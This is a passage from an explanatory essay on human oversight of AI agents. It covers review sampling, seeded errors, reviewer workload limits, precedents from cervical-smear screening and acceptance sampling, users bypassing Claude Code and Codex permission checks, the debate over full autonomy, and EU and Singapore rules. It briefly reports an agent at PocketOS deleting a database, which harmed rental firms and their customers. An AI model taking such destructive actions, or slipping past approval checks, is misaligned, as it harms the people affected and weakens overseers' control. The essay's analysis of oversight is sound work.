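The screen should hide the automated reviewer's verdict until the clerk has decided. At the kettle company, a clerk who knows that the automated reviewer has approved a refund has less reason to look for a problem. When Pochampally checked an automated rule against human judgment, two reviewers labelled 200 tool calls, half of which the rule had accepted, without seeing the rule's verdict or each other's labels. For an escalated action, the reason for the doubt can be useful, so the screen could show it after the clerk has recorded a first opinion.

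### How much one reviewer can handle

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. For example, the kettle company could limit a clerk to 40 reviews a day. The policy normally requires 25, but if a confusing new promotion makes the automated reviewer escalate 30 actions instead of 5, the total reaches 50. The company then has to find a second clerk or let ten customers wait, whereas without a limit the first clerk would probably read faster to get through all 50.

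The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is the most direct measure of the catch rate among the warning signs that Reid and colleagues suggest tracking. To make a seeded error, the company can take a real refund from last month and change the customer or the amount. Software blocks the payment whatever the clerk decides. The company can also replay past mistakes and near misses.

One seeded error a day gives a rough measure. If clerks catch 18 of 30 in a month, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 42% to 75%. After three months at the same rate, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. The result probably overstates the clerks' catch rate for real errors, because in the invented month they would see 30 seeded errors and only three real bad actions among the random reviews. Frequent test cases may also keep clerks alert, which would be a benefit, but then the company couldn't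 expect the same catch rate if it removed the test cases.

Seeded errors cover only the mistakes someone thought to invent, so Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing everyday decisions with unhurried ones. Experienced staff judge a set of past actions with as much time and information as they need. If they identify 20 bad actions and the clerks on duty had caught 12 of them, the clerks missed 40% of the mistakes that careful review can find. If 1% of actions are bad, a random set would need about 2,000 actions to include 20 bad ones. Using escalated actions and cases that later led to complaints would cost less, but the resulting catch rate may not apply to routine work.

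Reid and colleagues advise that people keep some decisions for themselves. For example, a clerk could handle three complaints a day from start to finish without seeing what the agent would do, which would add half an hour to the day at ten minutes each. The company can then run the agent on the same complaints in a test environment and compare the decisions. This may reveal patterns in the agent's decisions that a clerk would accept if they saw the agent's proposals first.

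### A precedent in medicine

US laboratories that examine cervical smears have followed a similar policy for decades. A screener checks each slide for abnormal cells. Most slides are negative, but a missed cancer can be fatal. The federal regulation is 42 CFR 493.1274, available online in the eCFR.

A supervisor has to confirm every slide that the screener interprets as abnormal. A supervisor or a suitably experienced screener also has to review at least 10% of the cases that screeners call negative. The laboratory selects these cases at random from its total caseload, but must include some from patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. It must complete the second review before reporting the results of the selected cases, but can report the other negative results after a single reading.

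The regulation also limits the workload. No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least an eight-hour workday, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. This limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener within that maximum, based partly on the 10% review, and reassesses it at least every six months. A screener who misses too much can therefore get a lower limit.

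If a patient has a serious finding, the laboratory must review that patient's available negative slides from the previous five years. When it finds a discrepancy that affects current care, it must notify the doctor and issue a corrected report. Similarly, if a clerk at the kettle company finds that the agent has refunded the wrong customer, someone should check the agent's earlier refunds to customers with similar names.

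Paxton (2010) writes in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that the law behind these limits followed a 1987 newspaper report on cut-rate "Pap mills", whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Paxton adds that the 100-slide limit began to loosen once laboratories adopted semi-automated screening devices. A limit on agent reviews could easily loosen in the same way, since a company with a new automated reviewer can argue that each human review now takes less effort.

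The regulation is a good precedent for reviewing all suspicious cases and a random sample of the rest, and for regulating the reviewer's workload as well as the sampling rate. It supports the 10% figure less strongly, since a fixed percentage suits laboratories no better than it suits companies with agents. Adding high-risk patients to the sample should catch more missed cases than a purely random 10%, but it makes the error rate harder to estimate unless the laboratory records each case's chance of selection. Smears are also easier to recheck than an agent's actions, because the slide stays in storage and results normally take a few days, whereas a customer may act on a wrong email within minutes.

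### When the rates should change

Manufacturers have long had formal rules for inspecting more after bad results and less after good ones. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and rejects the whole batch if the sample has too many defects. The tianpan.co blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposes using this method for AI agents. A batch might be one day's support summaries from a single workflow, and people would review the rest of it if the sample was bad.

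The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has three levels of inspection. Inspectors start at the normal level and switch as follows:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches out of five or fewer in a row fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
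| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting batches | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

A supplier needs ten good batches to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad batch. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the producer to correct the cause of the defects before tightened inspection can end. This is a sensible rule for agents too, because an unexplained fault can disappear for a week and then return. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), relaxes inspection further by letting inspectors skip randomly chosen batches once a producer has qualified.

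An agent's actions arrive one at a time, so a method for continuous production fits them better. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes a plan by H. F. Dodge. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction. After one defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires a return to full inspection if production stops for more than three operating days or the product's configuration changes.

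Suppose the kettle company applies Dodge's plan to its ordinary refunds, with a clean run of 100 and a sampling rate of 10%. If 1% of refunds are bad and the clerk recognises them all, the plan alternates between full review and sampling, and the clerk reviews about 23% of refunds in the long run. If the clerk recognises only 13.6% of the bad ones, clean runs are more common and the clerk reviews about 11%. The plan therefore reduces review when the clerk misses more errors, which is when the company needs more of it. Any rule that reduces review after a clean record has this flaw, so the company should count a clean record only while clerks are catching enough of the seeded errors.

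The kettle company could use these rules:

- After a change of model, a clerk reviews the first 100 ordinary refunds and the first 100 ordinary emails before they go out. At four minutes each, this takes about 13 hours.
- After the agent gains a new tool or permission, a clerk reviews the first 100 actions that use it.
- After a bad action in the random sample, someone looks for the cause and checks similar past actions. The clerk reviews every action of that kind until the company has fixed the cause and 100 in a row are good.
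- After three months with no bad refunds in the sample, the company halves the rate for ordinary refunds from 10% to 5%, and it never goes below 2%.

If reviewers found no bad refunds for three months, they would have checked about 810. Assuming they catch 60% of bad refunds, the company could then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.62% of these refunds were bad.

The company can change the review rates without making the error estimate invalid, as long as each action keeps the weight that applied when it was sampled. Each reviewed refund from before the change still counts as 10 refunds, and each later one counts as 20. Ameur and colleagues prove that their confidence sequence stays valid when past results determine the next audit rate, but only if the agent doesn't change, so the company has to start a new estimate after a model update.

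The comparison with manufacturing is also weakest here. ISO's standard covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and the Department of Defense requires each batch to be produced under essentially the same conditions. A kettle factory can come close to that. An agent deals with different customers every day, its vendor may update the model, and a new promotion can change half of its cases overnight, so its past record is a less reliable guide to its future performance than a factory's is.

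A factory can also keep a batch in the warehouse until the inspector has finished, and send it back if the sample is bad. An agent's emails have usually been sent by the time someone reviews them. The kettle company's one-hour delay works somewhat like the warehouse, because a clerk who finds a bad refund in the sample can stop the others still in the queue. When actions must happen at once, the company can do little more about a bad batch than apologise to everyone affected.

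Finally, the tables in the 1989 standard cover acceptable defect rates of 0.01% and above, and the Department of Defense warns against using them where quality is in the range of a few defects per million. An agent that can delete the customer database may need to be more reliable than that, and a clean record can't show that it is. Combining the break-even rule with the rule of three gives *n*, the number of clean reviews the company would need before it could justify removing the gate on cost alone, from the loss avoided (*L*) and the cost of a review (*r*):

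*n* = 3 × *L* ÷ *r*

For a $200 refund and a $1 review, that is 600 clean reviews, or about five months at four a day. For a bulk deletion that could cause a $50,000 loss and costs $5 to review, it is 30,000 clean reviews, or 82 years at one a day.

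## Why are deployers removing human approval, and what holds them back?

Many users stopped approving their agents' actions before any company changed a default. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's August article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that approved shell commands in advance. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a tool such as Python. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

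The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, and some of those sessions may have run on disposable machines that held nothing valuable. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but that click is reasonable if the command is harmless.

OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff, who presumably know the risks better than most. Until April, Codex users could either approve each request to leave the sandbox, often for a network call or a short script, or choose Full Access, which removed both the sandbox and the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switched to Full Access, while a "sizable minority" in the company's internal traffic allowed every command that began with "python".

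### How a strict gate can backfire

Trębacz and colleagues argue that this friction harms security, because each unnecessary prompt gives people another reason to switch the approval gate off. A stricter gate can therefore stop fewer bad actions than a looser one that people leave on.

Suppose users catch 60% of bad actions when they see an approval prompt, as in Yan's experiment, but bypass the prompts in 25% of sessions. If bad actions are spread evenly across sessions, the prompts stop 45% of them (0.75 × 0.60), and a looser check that everyone leaves on is better if it stops more than that. If users catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the looser check needs to stop just over 10%.

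Bad actions may not be spread evenly. If people bypass approval prompts mostly for throwaway projects, the prompts protect more of what matters than the 45% figure suggests. But people might instead bypass them mostly in long, ambitious sessions, where the agent has more chances to do damage.

The argument also applies only to gates that the annoyed person can switch off. A developer can bypass prompts on their own laptop, but a clerk at the kettle company can't change a refund limit in the payment software. The argument also supports only reducing the number of prompts, not removing them all. One alternative is a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

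The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. That fits the argument, but Anthropic's figures on bypassing predate the new default, so they can't show whether fewer people bypass the checks now.

### What deployers gain

An agent that needs approval can't work through the night. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed code changes). If the agent had needed approval, a single prompt at 10:15 could have stopped it until morning.

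Approval also limits how many agents one person can run. If four agents each ask for approval every five minutes, their user gets 48 requests an hour and, at 30 seconds each, spends 24 minutes of that hour answering them. The Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when necessary. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

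Anthropic reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure mostly measures how many prompts the company removed, since an agent can run for longer without getting more done.

A more relevant figure is that auto mode users among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise adopters ship about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and people chose whether to use auto mode, so the gap could reflect who chose it. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If half of auto mode users are heavy users, compared with one in five of the others, auto mode users average 7.5 pull requests and the others average 6, a 25% gap even though auto mode has no effect.

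Some of the 25% is probably real, because an agent that doesn't stop can finish more work. But pull requests are a poor measure of value, because someone has to review them and one large change can be worth more than several small ones. A convincing test would randomly assign teams to a mode and count the work they still considered useful a month later.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions. It sells models built to run for hours, and customers who pay by usage pay more when their agents do more work.

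Deployers of consumer agents face similar pressure, since an agent that asks about every purchase saves its user little effort. In early 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that technology companies were holding back agents that buy things on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. OpenAI's dots can now send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Users can still write rules that require approval, but they have to choose to do so.

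### How the defaults changed

Anthropic moved Claude Code from human approval to automated review in stages, all in 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Anthropic announces the new default and stops charging most subscribers for the automated reviewer's usage |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| By September 28 | Version 2.1.283 extends the default to every plan and cloud provider, including Enterprise |
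| October 22 | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week |

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on August 14 that the first switch had taken effect. Anthropic had initially made the change opt-in for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it, and planned to switch them within about a month. By September 28, Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, was describing auto mode as the default in version 2.1.283. Anthropic promised Enterprise customers of the other Claude apps that it would email their administrators before any switch, but gave no date.

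According to Anthropic's current documentation, the default applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Unattended automated runs start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code then denies any action that would need approval. Organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also start in manual mode, but their users can switch. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

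Users who prefer manual approval can keep it, but the product encourages them to switch to auto mode. People who had already chosen another mode may get a one-time question about switching. In manual mode, prompts for shell commands can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who is tired of prompts can easily switch while answering one. When Claude presents a plan, the first option is normally to approve it and continue in auto mode.

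Auto mode also prompts Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Such questions can prevent mistakes that an automated reviewer would struggle to catch. For example, a reviewer can block a deletion that looks dangerous but can't determine which of two similar customers the user meant.

Under the new default, people may still review an agent's work afterward. Nuro's engineers, for example, read the agent's pull requests in the morning. But that review may not cover other things the agent did overnight, such as changing a database or calling a paid service. If nobody checks those actions, the agent takes them with full autonomy, even though a person approves its code.

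### The case for full autonomy

Trębacz and colleagues want a future in which agents can have "the same level of permissions as employees". They write that this is not yet the case, but add in a footnote that the "far future" they have in mind could come as soon as late 2026.

Supporters of removing human approval point out that employers don't approve every email an employee sends. Employers choose people carefully, limit what each one can access and deal with mistakes afterwards. If an agent makes no more mistakes than an employee, supporters see little reason to supervise it more closely. Their case is stronger because human reviewers miss most dangerous commands, so removing the check gives up little protection. Trębacz and colleagues add that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page.

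However, the comparison with employees supports only partial autonomy. A shop assistant may need a manager's signature for a large refund, so an agent with the same permissions would need one too. Employees also tend to make different mistakes, whereas thousands of companies may run the same model and suffer the same fault on the same day.

Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 paper describes two broader views. One is that strong AI could compensate for human error and irrationality. The other is that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Both concern what AI might eventually become, so they have little bearing on whether the kettle company should let today's agent delete customer records.

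A further argument is that better alignment, meaning training that makes a model do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary, because a reviewer will have nothing to catch if the agent reliably pursues the user's goals.

### The case against it

In the 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. By this definition, an agent can work without human review and still not be fully autonomous. The kettle company's agent has a fixed set of tools, so it would fall one level below full autonomy on their five-level scale even if nobody checked its refunds.

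They collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. They then considered how handing over more control affects each value. Efficiency and helpfulness can improve, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grow. An early mistake can spread through later steps, and individually harmless actions can combine to do harm. An agent that writes its own code can also create security problems its developers didn't foresee.

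The paper concludes that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and it favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. It lists the possible harms carefully but doesn't measure how often they occur, so it can't show that they outweigh the benefits in a particular deployment. "No clear benefit" also seems too strong, given the efficiency gains the paper itself describes.

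Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The example shows the value of a person with independent evidence. It supports approval prompts less strongly, because a clerk who sees only "Refund $60 to customer 4417?" has nothing to check the request against.

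In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues object that the argument from alignment relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, since an agent flexible enough to serve many people will have users whose needs conflict. Training on people's approval won't solve the problem if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent.

Both sides accept that people are bad at supervising agents. OpenAI and Anthropic respond by having a model do most of the supervision, while Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the human reviewer's job and protect the reviewer's skills.

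### Where the two sides differ

People disagree partly because they expect agents to make mistakes at different rates. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, a two-minute review pays for itself on refunds above $167. If better agents cut the error rate to 0.1%, the threshold rises to about $1,670, and the kettle company could issue nearly all its refunds without human approval. But at the same catch rate, a $5 review of a deletion that could cost $50,000 still pays for itself unless fewer than one deletion in 6,000 is bad. As agents improve, the case for removing approval could therefore become clear for refunds long before it does for deletions.

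People disagree less about actions that can't be undone. Even the enthusiasts in Vorwerck's article keep some approvals. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman says. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Zhou switches to manual review before the agent comments on a colleague's code. Because Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, the limits they place on it are better evidence than their praise.

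The person who removes human approval may not be the one who suffers from the agent's mistakes. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the database, the rental firms and their customers suffered much of the harm. Suppose a misdirected email costs the kettle company $10 in apologies and costs the customer whose details it reveals $200. If 1% of emails are bad and a clerk catches 60% of those, a 25-cent review saves the company 6 cents on average, but saves the company and its customers $1.26 together. The company has no financial reason to pay for the review, although its customers would want it to.

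Competition makes it harder for companies to wait before removing approval. Approval visibly slows work every day, while the disaster it prevents may be years away. If one in 6,000 bulk deletions is harmful, a company that runs one bulk deletion a day without approval has a 94% chance of getting through a year unharmed. Most companies that removed approval would therefore look sensible, and their more careful rivals would look slow. It is unclear how much those rivals lose by keeping approval. The closest thing to a published estimate is the 25% gain in pull requests, and much of that gain may come from self-selection.

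A rule that applies to every competitor would remove this disadvantage, and liability would make companies count losses that now fall on others.

### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The amount of oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The Act also requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

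Article 14 gives people the power to intervene but does not oblige them to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for some police and border work. Article 14 sets no sampling rate.

High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. An agent that rejected job applicants would probably qualify, but the kettle company's agent almost certainly would not, because answering complaints and refunding small sums are not listed as high-risk uses.

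These duties do not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Without the amendment, the duties would have applied to uses such as hiring from August 2026. Companies are removing approval from agents well before Europe's main rule on human oversight takes effect.

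Singapore has addressed agents more directly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a January notice from the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as guidance for organisations, so it does not have the force of law. The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the regulator responsible for digital media and communications. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and recommends approval at significant checkpoints instead. These can include:

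- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval.

If the kettle company treated every payment and message as a checkpoint, a clerk would have to approve all 200 consequential actions a day. IMDA probably doesn't intend this. Elsewhere it gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, and it also describes letting the agent work without approval, with a possible audit later. The framework therefore leaves each company to decide how much approval is enough.

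IMDA is more specific about checking the reviewers. It recommends tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, and looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are approving actions automatically. It also says the system should deny an action if nobody is available to approve it. IMDA's guidance on human oversight does not set a sampling rate either, unlike the US rule on cervical smears.

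One of the framework's case studies shows how a single approval can cover many actions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one considered decision a month instead of approving every salary, but a wrong payment within the limits could still get through.

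### Liability and insurance

A company may be liable for its agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned a chatbot rather than an agent, but the same reasoning could easily extend to an agent that sends emails itself.

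Responsibility is harder to divide when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. IMDA advises deployers to define each company's responsibilities in their contracts, including security arrangements and performance guarantees, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps in these terms leave them with more risk than they can accept. A small company such as the kettle seller may have little power to negotiate these terms.

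Insurers could also reward careful deployers, for example by charging lower premiums to companies that require human approval for deletions. But methods for pricing agent failures and deciding who is responsible for them are still at an early stage. An insurer would need to know how often an agent's actions are bad and how many of those a reviewer stops. A company that has removed human review will find it harder to supply either figure.
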